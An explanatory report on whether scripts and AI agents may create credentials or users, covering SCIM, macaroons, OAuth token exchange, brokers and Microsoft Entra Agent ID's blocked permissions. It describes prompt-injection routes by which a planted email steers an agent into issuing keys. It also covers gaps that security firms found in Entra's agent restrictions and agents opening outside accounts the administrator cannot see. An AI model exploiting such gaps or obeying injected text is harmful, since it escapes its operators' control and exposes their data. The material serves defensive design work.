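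**SCIM**, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a standard for creating and closing accounts from a company's staff directory. When the personnel department adds an employee to the directory, a program called a connector sends each service a request to create an account for her. When she leaves, the connector sends requests to disable those accounts. With SCIM, the deployment script doesn't need permission to create users.

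But the connector is itself a program with a credential, so SCIM only moves the power to create users. Someone who steals that credential or can add false entries to the directory can request accounts for people who don't exist. The move is still worthwhile, because one dedicated connector is easier to guard than a scope that any script might hold. SCIM suits employees better than the hairdressing chains' technicians, who aren't in the calendar company's directory. PropelAuth lists its SCIM permissions separately from those for creating users, so an auditor who wants to know which keys can add people should check both.

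**Approval by a person** lets a script request a credential but not issue one, because the host holds the request until the administrator accepts it.

The risk is that the administrator will approve everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, and requests to create keys should be much rarer than a coding agent's prompts. But forty separate requests would encourage careless approval. Parkinson and colleagues suggest grouping requests and basing the explanation on facts the credential issuer holds, because an attacker may control the agent's own account of what it needs. The host could show the administrator a single list of forty keys with the exact scopes of each, and ignore any reason the script gives.

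**Attenuation**, which means adding restrictions to an existing token, comes closest to what one customer wanted in the Fly.io forum thread *fly tokens cannot create new tokens*. The customer was setting up one app per client and wanted each app to create and destroy its own machines. Fly.io refused when the customer tried to use an organisation-wide token to create a token for one app. One reply explained that tokens can't create tokens "by design" and advised logging in as a user. Another pointed out that the customer could restrict the existing token, for example to one app, without contacting Fly.io's server. The customer was delighted and asked why the error message didn't include this option.

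The narrower token is a new credential that Fly.io will accept, so making it counts as issuing a credential. Fly.io doesn't let anyone use a token to request new tokens from the server, but anyone who holds a token can derive a weaker one from it. Its customers can meet the need because the ban is only partial. On a platform that banned both, the administrator would have to approve the forty keys or create them by hand.

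### What the ban costs

Suppose she creates the forty keys by hand and replaces them four times a year, spending five minutes on each. That takes about 13 hours a year. If there is a 1% chance each year that a thief gets the script's key, a ban is worth this effort only if the power to create keys would add more than 1,300 hours' worth of damage to a theft. The added damage could easily exceed that if new keys can hold any scope, because the thief could delete everything the company has at the host.

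A platform sets one rule for all its customers, including those whose keys hold the scope without needing it. On average, the ban prevents more than it costs if

p × L > u × C

where p is the yearly chance that a thief gets a key with the scope, L the extra damage he can do by issuing, u the share of keys with the scope that need it, and C the yearly cost of doing without it. If only one such key in twenty needs the scope, the extra damage has to average just 67 hours' worth. Over-granting therefore strengthens the case for a ban, because removing an unneeded scope costs its owner nothing. But a default that keeps the scope off most keys raises u, and so weakens the case again.

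These numbers are invented, and C is easy to underestimate. Many companies manage their infrastructure as code. They describe their servers, accounts and permissions in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates whatever the files list. A second developer can review a change before the tool applies it, and when someone deletes an account's entry from the files, the tool can delete the account. If automated creation is banned, an administrator has to do this work by hand on a website, repeating the same steps forty times with nobody checking. But the tool's own credential must be able to create everything in the files, which makes it one of the most valuable secrets the company has.

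A ban can also drive people to less safe workarounds. The GitLab customer whose group token couldn't create tokens found that a personal token could. A script that uses an administrator's personal token can do much of what she can. Colleagues who each need to create keys may share her password instead, and then nobody can tell which of them acted. In either case, the ban doesn't stop a thief who steals her token or password from creating keys. There is no good figure for how often bans lead to such workarounds.

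Some businesses need automated credentials that can create users. PropelAuth describes an "onboarding" agent whose key can only create users and organisations. It also offers a scope for creating API keys on behalf of its customers' own users. Without these narrow scopes, a customer who wanted to automate sign-ups would have to give the agent a "Full Access" key, which can make any call and is meant for services that need broad access. Most of the reasons for a ban don't apply to the new users, since they are only customers of the product.

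### When a weaker rule is enough

A subset rule with tree revocation lets a key create child keys, but only with scopes it already has, and revoking the key also revokes all its descendants.

| Situation | Complete ban on creating keys | Subset rule with tree revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The script needs forty keys | A person must create or approve them | The script creates them |
| A thief creates keys with a stolen one | The host refuses | The keys have no extra scopes and end with the stolen one |
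| Nobody notices the theft | The thief has one working key | The thief has many, with the same scopes |
| The developers revoke the script's key | The chains' keys keep working | The chains' keys stop and need replacing |
| What the host must get right | The refusal | The subset check, the record of parents, and limits on expiry, addresses and use |

The weaker rule is enough when the host enforces everything in the last row and a key has no other way to gain authority. The extra damage from issuing keys is then mostly the time spent tracing more keys in the records. That is unlikely to reach 1,300 hours, so a ban would create more work for the calendar company than it prevented.

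The outage in the fourth row may make the administrator slower to revoke a leaked key. GitGuardian says that companies already leave leaked keys in place because they fear breaking something, and revoking this one would stop forty calendars. But she can give the script a new key and let it create forty replacements within minutes, which would take her more than three hours by hand.

A ban is the better choice on a platform that doesn't record which key created each new key, or that has as many ways to gain greater authority as AWS. A ban is also easier to check. The administrator can try to create a key with the script's credential and see whether the host rejects the request, while testing a subset rule means trying every scope and every limit.

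The weaker rule doesn't work for creating users who join the company's own account. A subset rule could limit a new user's scopes, but once the thief logs in as k.meyer, he has a session that isn't derived from the stolen key, and he can vote wherever the host counts approvals. The host could tie k.meyer to that key and disable his login when someone revokes the key, but then a real technician would lose his login every time the company replaced the script's key. A platform that wants to allow automated sign-ups for staff would do better to hold each new account until a person confirms who it belongs to.

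## How autonomous agents are authorised

The deployment script does the same few things every time it runs, so the administrator can read it and list every request it might send. Suppose the calendar company now uses an AI agent to set up new customers, and the agent appears in the host's records as "setup-agent". Each hairdressing chain emails a description of its branches, opening hours and staff. The agent reads the email, decides what to do, and uses tools to create storage, deploy a copy of the calendar and reply to the chain. When several emails arrive at once, it starts another agent for each.

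### What changes when the holder is an agent

The administrator has to choose setup-agent's scopes before she knows which steps it will take. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from a set of records. It could process the records locally or send them to an outside service, which would disclose them to another company. The report might look the same either way, so a finished task doesn't prove that the agent stayed within the authority its user gave it. An administrator who wants the agent to succeed whichever route it takes will tend to grant the scopes for every route.

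Setup-agent can also take instructions from the wrong person. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it may mistake part of the material for an instruction. Planting text to cause this mistake is called prompt injection. For example, a stranger could send an email that looks like a chain's order but also asks for a login at the host. If setup-agent complies, the host receives a valid credential with the right scope, and nothing in the request shows that the stranger prompted it.

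*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes prompt injection as a way around authorisation and a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. It proposes recording who passed authority to whom and where each piece of information came from, and checking both records at every call. An agent could then use the opening hours given in an email, but could not create a login on the email's instructions.

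The argument for a ban rested partly on how often keys leak, but an attacker who steers an agent through prompt injection can misuse its key even if the key has never left the company's server. Letting the agent create keys or users also makes a successful injection last longer. An attacker who can only steer setup-agent loses his influence once it stops working from his text. If it can create keys, he can try to make it create one and send him the secret, after which he no longer needs the agent. Where a host adds users by invitation, he needs only an invitation to his own address.

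Agents also work fast and in many copies. If forty copies of setup-agent share one key, the host's records can't show which copy did what. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent working on part of a task may carry on after the agent that started it has changed its plan.

Common software for building agents leaves much of the authorisation to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of three such packages: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but they don't authorise each call to those tools. A developer who gave setup-agent a tool for inviting users would have to add a separate check on whom it invites.

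### An agent with its own account

An agent can have its own account, act for a user, hold a token limited to its task, or send its requests through a broker. Who can issue credentials depends on the arrangement.

If setup-agent has its own account, the host treats it as a principal with its own scopes and records its actions under that account. Google Cloud gives each agent its own principal and ties the agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere. Microsoft also has a separate type of identity for agents.

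Only the administrator can issue credentials unless she grants that power to an agent and the platform allows the grant. A platform can therefore prevent all agents from receiving it. Firm limits of this kind have some support. OpenAI has argued that agents should be unable to take some actions at all and should need a person's renewed approval for others. China's industry ministry advises companies not to let agents use administrator privileges.

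But a platform can apply a rule for agents only if it identifies the credential's holder as an agent. If the administrator pastes deploy-bot's key into setup-agent's settings, the host will apply its rules for service accounts to the agent, so a ban that covers agents but not ordinary API keys is easy to bypass by accident.

### An agent acting for a user

With OAuth, the administrator logs in, sees which scopes the agent is requesting, and approves them. The authorisation server, the part of the service that issues tokens, then gives the agent a token for those scopes. The agent never receives her password.

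Here the authorisation server issues the tokens, and a person starts each new grant. She can still agree to a scope for creating users if the service offers one. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that OAuth scopes limit what an application may do for a user, but don't determine what the user herself may do. The paper also considers OAuth poorly suited to agents that delegate work to other agents. In its example, a developer's coding agent gives part of its job to an agent that handles support tickets. This would require several nested tokens, each with contents fixed when the server issued it.

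Token exchange (RFC 8693) is the existing standard for this situation. Suppose the administrator has authorised setup-agent, which needs a different token for the host's storage service. The agent sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which represents the administrator, and an "actor token", which represents the agent. It also names the service and scopes it is requesting. The server checks both tokens against its own policy and either returns a new token or refuses.

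The new token can name the administrator as the subject and setup-agent as the "actor". If setup-agent passes the storage work to another agent, "storage-agent", a further exchange can produce a token with storage-agent as the current actor and setup-agent nested inside that entry as an earlier actor. If a request contains only a subject token, the server can't record an actor, and setup-agent impersonates the administrator.

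Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors in this record as information only. So the storage service may not reject storage-agent merely because it distrusts setup-agent. An investigator can still use the full record afterwards.

A subject token may include a "may_act" entry naming who is allowed to act for the administrator, and the authorisation server can refuse to issue a token to anyone else. The server should also authenticate whoever requests the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token could use the server to exchange it for other tokens.

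The standard lets a server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. The server's policy therefore determines whether setup-agent can effectively issue credentials. If the server approves every exchange, the agent can obtain any credentials it requests, even though the server creates them.

The record of actors isn't yet reliable across companies either. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, say the standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending and checking the record over several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the record each service sees. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that different kinds of token also have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person. Both documents are drafts.

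### A token that its holder can narrow

Fly.io's customers can make weaker versions of their tokens because the tokens are macaroons, a format in which the holder can add restrictions but can't remove them.

Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, H(key, text), which turns a key and a piece of text into a short string. Only someone with the key can compute the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the key.

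Suppose the calendar company's host adopts macaroons. It keeps a secret K on its own servers. When the administrator creates a token, the host gives it an identifier n and computes

s₀ = H(K, n)

The token consists of n and s₀. Setup-agent wants to give storage-agent a version that can only reach the storage of one hairdressing chain. It writes the restriction c₁, "storage only", and uses s₀ as the key to compute

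s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

It then adds c₂, "chain 12 only", in the same way:

s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)

Storage-agent receives n, c₁, c₂ and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When it sends a request, the host starts from K and n and repeats the calculation with the restrictions listed in the token. If the result matches s₂, nobody has altered the list. The host then allows the request only if it satisfies every restriction.

Storage-agent can't remove "chain 12 only", because making a valid token without that restriction requires s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. It can't change the restriction to "chain 13 only" for the same reason. It can add a third restriction, "all chains", because it can compute the next hash from s₂, but the host would still enforce "chain 12 only", so the agent would gain no extra access.

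Setup-agent can do all this without contacting the host. In the Fly.io thread *fly tokens cannot create new tokens*, the customer praised the method for "zero latency for me and zero load for you". Only a logged-in user can have the server create a token, but anyone who holds a token can derive a weaker one from it. A thief can therefore derive any number of weaker tokens from a stolen one, but he can't use them to do anything he couldn't do with the original.

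The format also helps with revocation because every derived token starts from the same n. If the host rejects n, they all stop working. This has much the same effect as Vault's token tree, but the host doesn't need a record of who derived what. An expiry date or address limit in the parent also applies to derived tokens, because it stays in the list. A limit on the number of uses still needs a shared count.

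Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that selects an agent's scopes by matching their meaning to the task, then uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening them. A macaroon's hash guarantees only that nobody has removed a restriction, so if the original selection is too broad, each later agent can inherit the mistake.

### A broker that keeps the credentials

A broker is a program that sits between the agent and the services the agent uses. It keeps the credentials and makes the approved calls itself. Noyan explains in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that credentials are kept from the agent because it can't misuse one it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons.

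Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built *MiniScope*, a broker for agents that work with a person's email, calendar and files. The agent submits a plan. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions the plan needs and asks the user to grant any that are missing. It then checks each call the agent makes and forwards the permitted calls with the user's real credentials.

To find the smallest set of permissions, MiniScope groups tools by the OAuth scopes that allow them. It treats a scope that allows more tools as broader, and so more sensitive. Software can then choose the permissions by solving a standard optimisation problem, without relying on a language model to judge what is safe. This matters because Zhu and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the model completely. Even then, the broker should not carry out any call outside the permissions granted at that point.

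In tests on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, the system made the agent 1% to 7% slower. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time and open-source models only 20% to 34%. The paper also reports six cases in which existing connections between AI assistants and outside services had more permissions than they needed.

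In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, a real user might well start approving requests without reading them. The simulation can't show this, because Zhu and colleagues assume that users decide sensibly.

There may be more than one smallest set of permissions, which *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss. For example, an agent might be able to find a meeting's time in either the user's calendar or her email. Neither permission includes the other, and the choice depends on how the software weighs them. MiniScope also can't stop a misled agent from making extra calls within a permission it already has, such as sending a second email.

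With a broker, the power to issue credentials belongs to the broker and to the user who approves its permissions. But if the administrator allowed setup-agent to request a key and the broker passed the host's reply back unchanged, the agent would hold a working secret that it could use without the broker. The broker should either refuse such calls or store the new key without returning it to the agent.

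### How a sub-agent gets access

A platform can let agents delegate work to other agents while still banning automated credentials from creating credentials or users. The ban is meant to prevent credentials that exceed or outlast the one that created them, and new users who can log in by themselves. Delegation doesn't require either of these. For example, storage-agent needs only part of setup-agent's authority, and only until it finishes its task.

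| How setup-agent is authorised | What storage-agent receives | Who creates it | If the administrator cuts off setup-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own account | A separate account with its own credential | The administrator or the platform | Storage-agent keeps working unless the platform links the two |
| Acting for a user, with token exchange | A token that lists it as the actor | The authorisation server | Depends on whether the server passes on the revocation |
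| Narrowed macaroon | A weaker version of setup-agent's token | Setup-agent | The token stops when the host rejects its identifier |
| Broker | No credential | Nobody | The broker refuses both agents' calls |

The last row extends MiniScope's design, since Zhu and colleagues leave systems with several agents to future work. Setup-agent creates a credential in only one of the four cases, and that credential can't have more privileges than setup-agent's own. None of the cases requires storage-agent to be a user with a login, so a ban on creating users need not prevent delegation.

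*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that sets coding agents' authority in two stages. Before an agent reads any of the project's files, the system predicts what the task will need and fixes an upper limit on authority for the whole task. When the agent later starts another agent, it states the new agent's role and job and proposes what access it should have. Text planted in the project's files might persuade the first agent to ask for too much, but the system fixed the upper limit before the agent read that text.

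*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests a further restriction called "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. An agent may need this restriction because it can be able to do a job without being able to judge which other agents to trust with it. Setup-agent could then have permission to write to storage but not to pass that permission on, or it might need an outside checker to approve the transfer. A platform could also prevent agents from ever being granted the right to pass on a particular scope, which would be much narrower than banning all delegation.

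### What narrowing leaves open

A narrowed token limits what storage-agent can do, but it may not show which agent acted. If setup-agent gives identical macaroons to two agents, the host can't tell them apart. Setup-agent could add a label to each macaroon as a restriction, but the record of who acted would then depend on setup-agent, which someone may have misled. With token exchange, the authorisation server can write that record itself.

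Knowing which agent acted doesn't settle who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains of delegation, in which the person at the start can't reasonably check an agent several steps away. They propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. Software can't pay damages, so the company operating the agent would presumably take on that liability. Tomašev and colleagues also want platforms to cancel tokens throughout a chain when monitoring finds suspicious behaviour in one agent.

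Cancelling a chain of authority is harder when agents share helpers. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority to it remains valid. If setup-agent and a billing agent both use storage-agent, cutting off setup-agent doesn't stop the billing work, but the administrator also can't assume that storage-agent has stopped.

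Narrow tokens can also add up to wide access. If one agent can read the customer database and write notes to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and send email, together they can send customers' phone numbers to a stranger, though neither could alone. Surapani and colleagues say the two main unsolved problems are limiting this kind of accumulation and checking authority at the moment of each call.

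Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to look for such combinations before a company puts its agents to work. He arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its departments at depth 1, and so on. The distance between two different resources is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources in different departments are at least 0.5 apart. Two in the same department are at most 0.25 apart, however sensitive they are.

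One agent counts as influencing another if it can write something the other reads, and if the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read reaches a threshold the company sets. Agents that can message each other can also count as influencing each other, because a reply can carry a planted instruction as easily as a request can. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes everything that the agents it influences, directly or indirectly, may do.

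Suppose an email agent reads customers' emails and writes notes to a folder in the support department. A billing agent reads both that folder and a customer database in another department. The folder and the database are at least 0.5 apart, so with a threshold of 0.5 the email agent influences the billing agent. The email agent's effective autonomy therefore includes reading the database, even though it has no scope for that. A stranger who plants an instruction in an email might reach the database through the notes.

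Parisel's method extends the idea of reachable authority from credentials to text. It is deliberately cautious, and Parisel says an influence path doesn't mean one agent can command another. In a company where most agents can message each other, the method could link nearly all of them, and the result would depend heavily on the threshold. Parisel illustrates the theory with an example, so it is still unclear how many of its warnings would be useful.

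Noyan suggests forbidding certain combinations of permissions outright. A company could then give an agent access to the database or to outgoing email, but not both. In the shared-folder example, the rule would work only if it covered the two agents together.

### How much of this has been tested

Most of these designs are proposals, and the published evaluations tend to measure something narrower than whether a design would stop a misled agent. The MiniScope experiments measured speed and how closely permissions fitted artificial tasks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audited real code, but only in three packages.

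Ibrahim and Li propose adding delegation rules on top of a company's existing permissions, without rewriting them. An agent could open a document only if the existing rules allowed it and a valid chain of delegation led back to a user. Each link could have its own conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or working only on secure hardware. They prove that the combination preserves the existing rules and measure how much it slows down permission checks on large artificial models. Their results are good evidence that the method is consistent, but don't show whether administrators would write sensible conditions.

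*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) deals with permissions that become outdated while an agent is working. In its example, a trading agent's authorised order is waiting in a queue when the market changes in a way that undermines the evidence that the agent trades safely. The system reduces the agent's limit and raises a version number from 41 to 42. The last checkpoint before the broker then rejects the order because its permission belongs to version 41. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker and does not claim that it would work in other fields.

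The same check would be useful for credentials. If the administrator withdrew setup-agent's permission to request keys, a request already in the queue should also fail. Otherwise the agent could receive a new key after losing permission to request one.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests assess the unauthorised effects an agent could still cause, as well as what it did during the test. An agent might complete a hundred set-ups without creating an unnecessary key, and so get a perfect score on a test that only measured its behaviour. But if it was able to create one, a single successful injection might make it do so.

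### Websites that don't enforce the ban

The host's ban covers only its own accounts and credentials. Many websites let anyone with an email address register, including the calendar company's, which wants hairdressers to be able to sign up without calling anyone.

If setup-agent can use a web browser and read a mailbox, it may be able to open an account with another hosting firm and create an API key there. To that firm, it would look like a new customer. A rule that only logged-in users can create keys wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be the logged-in user. The new account would give it no access to the calendar company's data at the first host, but the agent could use the account to run programs or store copies of data it already had, and the administrator wouldn't know that the account existed.

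Some agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, sign their requests so that websites can recognise them, and Cloudflare can check such signatures for its customers. A site could use the signatures to turn agents away from its registration page. This works only for agents whose makers choose to sign requests, so the administrator also needs her own controls. She can limit which websites setup-agent can reach, and keep it away from any mailbox or payment card it could use to register.

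## A ban tested: Microsoft's blocked permissions for agents

Entra Agent ID, a part of Microsoft's login service that gives AI agents their own kind of identity, has a list of permissions that administrators can't give them. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Several security firms have tested it, so there is some evidence of how well such a ban works on a real platform.

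### How Entra separates issuing from acting

Suppose the calendar company registers setup-agent with Entra. The administrator first creates a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for every agent made from it. She then creates an agent identity for setup-agent. This identity holds the agent's permissions, such as permission to read the mailbox where the chains' orders arrive. A billing agent could have its own identity under the same blueprint. Each tenant that uses the blueprint also has a blueprint principal, the identity under which the blueprint acts there.

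An agent identity has no password, key or certificate, so the program that runs setup-agent must use a token exchange. The program sends Entra the blueprint's credential and names setup-agent. Entra returns an exchange token that works only for that agent. The program sends this token back as proof of identity and receives an access token for the mailbox, with setup-agent's permissions.

Compass Security, a firm that tests companies' defences, found that a blueprint principal's own tokens carried only two permissions, to create agent identities and to manage the user accounts attached to them, even when an administrator had consented to others. So the blueprint can't read mail, though it can create an agent that does. Semperis, which sells protection for login systems, reports that the API rejects attempts to add a credential to Setup-agent, so that agent can read mail but can't get its own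 credential.

This protects the company from a misled agent, but not from a thief who has the blueprint's credential. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, and its credential gives access to all of them. The protection also depends on keeping that credential away from the agent. If the credential is a secret in a file that setup-agent can read, an injected instruction could make the agent send it to a stranger. Microsoft advises against using such secrets for privileged blueprints.

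An agent can also have a user account, for services such as Teams that require one. The account can't have a password or passkey and can be accessed only through its permanent link to the agent identity, so a thief couldn't log in to it directly the way he could log in to k.meyer. But Microsoft's other services treat the account as a user, so a rule that counts approvals by user accounts might have to exclude it.

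### What Microsoft forbids

Microsoft says many powerful functions in Entra "assume a human administrator with careful intent". An agent acts quickly and can behave unpredictably, so one with access to those functions might delete users or change security settings across the whole company. Microsoft therefore blocks agents from holding many of the permissions that give this access. Even an administrator can't consent to a blocked permission for an agent, and a program that tries to grant one gets an error.

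During the preview, Microsoft listed 59 blocked permissions in Microsoft Graph, its API for a company's directory, mail and files. They include permissions to create agent identities and blueprints, manage all applications, write to all user accounts, invite users and change users' passwords. The list also includes some permissions unrelated to creating credentials or users, such as reading everyone's chats.

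Agents can hold only the Entra administrative roles that Microsoft lists as allowed. The list has more than eighty roles but excludes Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Agents also can't hold customer-defined roles or join groups that can be assigned roles.

Microsoft says the allowed roles and permissions "will evolve over time", and it updated the page of blocked permissions three days before general availability. Microsoft can therefore tighten or relax the ban, so a customer who relies on one entry has to keep checking that it is still on the list. The ban applies only to the new agent identities. Semperis notes that older agents from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, run as ordinary service principals, so the list presumably doesn't cover them.

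### What Compass could still grant

In tests published in June 2026, Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, across 79 resources such as Graph and the APIs of other services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Those totals are a poor measure of safety, because an agent needs some permissions to be useful and many are harmless. But Compass classed six of the allowed permissions, all in Graph, as dangerous. Five concern administrative roles or privileged groups, and one concerns applications.

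Microsoft blocks Application.ReadWrite.All, which lets its holder manage every application in the tenant. But it allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which lets its holder add credentials to existing applications. An attacker who adds a credential can then act as the application, so he doesn't need the broader permission.

The same problem appears with other entries on the list.

| Blocked for agents | Allowed when tested | What either makes possible |
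|---|---|---|
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Application.ReadUpdate.All | Adding credentials to an existing application |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory | Giving someone an administrative role |
| UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All | Permissions beginning "UserAuthMethod-" | Changing users' credentials |
| Group.ReadWrite.All | The Windows 365 Administrator role | Changing security groups |

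In a demonstration, Compass used the allowed permission in the second row to make another account a Global Administrator, so an agent could assign that role even though it couldn't hold it. The third row comes from Datadog Security Labs, which found on 6 July 2026 that agents could still hold those permissions. They aren't among Compass's six, so there may be other gaps that neither firm has listed.

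An agent can use these permissions only if an administrator grants them, which a careful administrator wouldn't do. But the ban is meant to stop careless administrators from granting such permissions, and it doesn't block these.

Compass found no limits on the roles an agent could hold in Azure, where companies rent servers and storage. An agent could even be an Owner, a role that includes deciding who else can access the same resources. Microsoft advises giving an agent Azure roles only for the specific resources it needs, which is sensible but leaves the choice to the administrator.

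Compass did the research in about two weeks and warns that Microsoft may change some of this behaviour. The research did not cover Conditional Access, Entra's rules on the conditions under which an identity may log in. Those rules could stop some misuse of a permission that Entra allows.

### A blueprint can always create agents

One of the blocked permissions, AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager, lets its holder create agent identities. Setup-agent can't have it, but Compass found it in every token that a blueprint principal obtained, even when neither Entra's website nor Graph showed that anyone had granted it. Semperis says every blueprint has it by default. An administrator who reviewed a blueprint's visible permissions could wrongly conclude that the blueprint can't create agents.

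A new agent can start with permissions, because Entra lets an administrator approve them once for a blueprint, and every agent made from that blueprint inherits them. If the administrator has approved Application.ReadUpdate.All this way, as in one of Compass's demonstrations, anyone with the blueprint's credential can create an agent that can add credentials to the company's applications from its first token. According to Semperis, the stable version of Graph doesn't show inherited permissions on the agent itself, although the test version does.

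If the blueprint already has agents with those permissions, creating another gives a thief with the blueprint's credential no further access, but it does make the thief harder to remove. When an administrator disables one suspicious agent, the thief can create another under a different name. To shut the thief out, the administrator has to remove the stolen credential from the blueprint, or disable the blueprint and stop all its agents.

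An administrator can't remove the credential if the blueprint belongs to another company. A software vendor can publish a blueprint for customers to add to their own tenants, but the vendor keeps the credential, which customers can't see or change. Compass showed that once a customer's administrator has consented, whoever holds the credential can create more agents in the customer's tenant, and these inherit the permissions the administrator approved. Each agent must have a sponsor, a person responsible for it, but in the demonstration naming an existing user was enough. Datadog compares the risk to the Midnight Blizzard intrusion, in which an application from one tenant gave the intruders access to another.

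### An agent with the AI Administrator role

Compass also ran about 460 tests of who can change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities. It tried actions such as adding a credential or a new owner with each of six administrative roles and 24 Graph permissions, and as an owner or sponsor of the object. Only 60 attempts succeeded. Two roles for managing ordinary applications gave no control over agents, and sponsors could only add more sponsors. Many of the refusals were unsurprising, since a permission to change a blueprint's branding should not allow changes to its credentials, but the results suggest that Microsoft has kept control of agents fairly narrow.

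The owners of a blueprint could do everything Compass tried on it, including adding credentials. So could holders of the Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator roles. Microsoft doesn't let agents hold the Agent ID Administrator role, but it lists AI Administrator among the roles they may hold.

These facts suggest that an agent with the AI Administrator role could add a credential to a blueprint and then act as any agent made from it. That would defeat much of the separation between issuing and acting. This is an inference, because each firm tested only half of it. Semperis assigned the role, which it considers over-permissioned, to agents' user accounts, but doesn't report using it from such an account to change a blueprint. Compass tested what the role can do, but doesn't report giving it to an agent. Entra might make a further check when the caller is an agent.

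Microsoft was also still revising the role. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits to its manuals, records that in April Microsoft held back an update to the role's description to discuss it further with its engineers. *Ai Administrator* (2026) records another change on 27 June, after Compass's tests. It lists tasks that include managing Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the policies for consent requests, but the list doesn't establish whether the role still gives access to blueprint credentials. A company can avoid the risk by not giving the role to agents.

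### A role that reached beyond agents

Agent ID Administrator is a role for people who manage agents, and Microsoft's documentation limited it to agents' identities and blueprints. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that a user with only this role could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add credentials to a service principal, so the user could then act as any of them.

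Silverfort thinks this happened because Microsoft built agent identities as a special type of service principal. The role's permission to change the owners of agents seems to have worked on service principals in general. The damage would have depended on what those other service principals could do. Silverfort found at least one highly privileged service principal in about 99% of the customer tenants it examined, although few of those tenants used the new role yet.

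Silverfort sells identity security, so it has a reason to make such findings sound serious, but Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March 2026, finished rolling out a fix on 9 April and paid a bounty. Attempts to use the role on other service principals now fail.

The role is for people, so the flaw wasn't a gap in the list of what agents may hold. But the ban faces a similar risk because of how Microsoft built agents. Semperis points out that agents' identities and user accounts inherit the features of ordinary service principals and users. Microsoft therefore has to enforce each restriction separately in every part of its software that handles them. A part that treats an agent's account as just another user may skip the restriction.

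### Blocking names and blocking effects

Microsoft uses a blocklist for Graph permissions, so agents can hold any permission it hasn't forbidden, and an allowlist for roles, so agents can hold only the roles it has approved. The difference matters most when Microsoft adds a permission or role, because agents can hold a new permission until someone notices that it is dangerous, but can't hold a new role until someone decides that it is safe. If a dangerous permission is missing from the blocklist, nobody may notice until an attacker uses it. An agent that needs a role missing from the allowlist can't do its job, and the customer will probably complain.

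If Microsoft used an allowlist for every permission, agents couldn't use any new API until someone had reviewed it. Microsoft could instead require approval only for permissions that change users, credentials, roles, groups or applications. There are fewer of those to review, and mistakes with them do more harm.

An allowlist wouldn't have kept the AI Administrator role from agents, because Microsoft had approved the role for them. Microsoft can also add powers to a role without changing its name, so a role that was safe when it went on the list can become dangerous later. Some of the other approved roles already look too powerful. Semperis says Exchange Administrator and Directory Synchronization Accounts belong in practice to the most sensitive tier, although Microsoft doesn't label them as privileged.

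Both lists block permissions or roles by name. A rule based on effects would instead reject any request by an agent to add a credential to a principal, whichever permission or role appeared to allow it. AWS's limit on managing identities from GetFederationToken sessions works this way. Such a rule would have applied even though Microsoft blocked one application permission and overlooked its near-equivalent.

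Entra's design already includes a rule of this kind. Nobody can add a credential to an agent identity, whatever their permissions. Compass, Datadog and Semperis all report this limit, and none found a way around it. The fix for Silverfort's finding is similar, as Entra now blocks the change of owner when the target isn't an agent.

Rules about effects take more work to build, because Microsoft would have to find every operation that adds a credential, creates a user or assigns a role, and apply the rule to each one. It would also have to decide how far to follow indirect effects. An agent with the Owner role in Azure might change the code of a more powerful program without sending a request to add a credential. A rule limited to direct effects would miss that but would still cover the first three rows of the table, where the agent itself has to send Entra a request to add a credential, assign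 a role or change a user's login.
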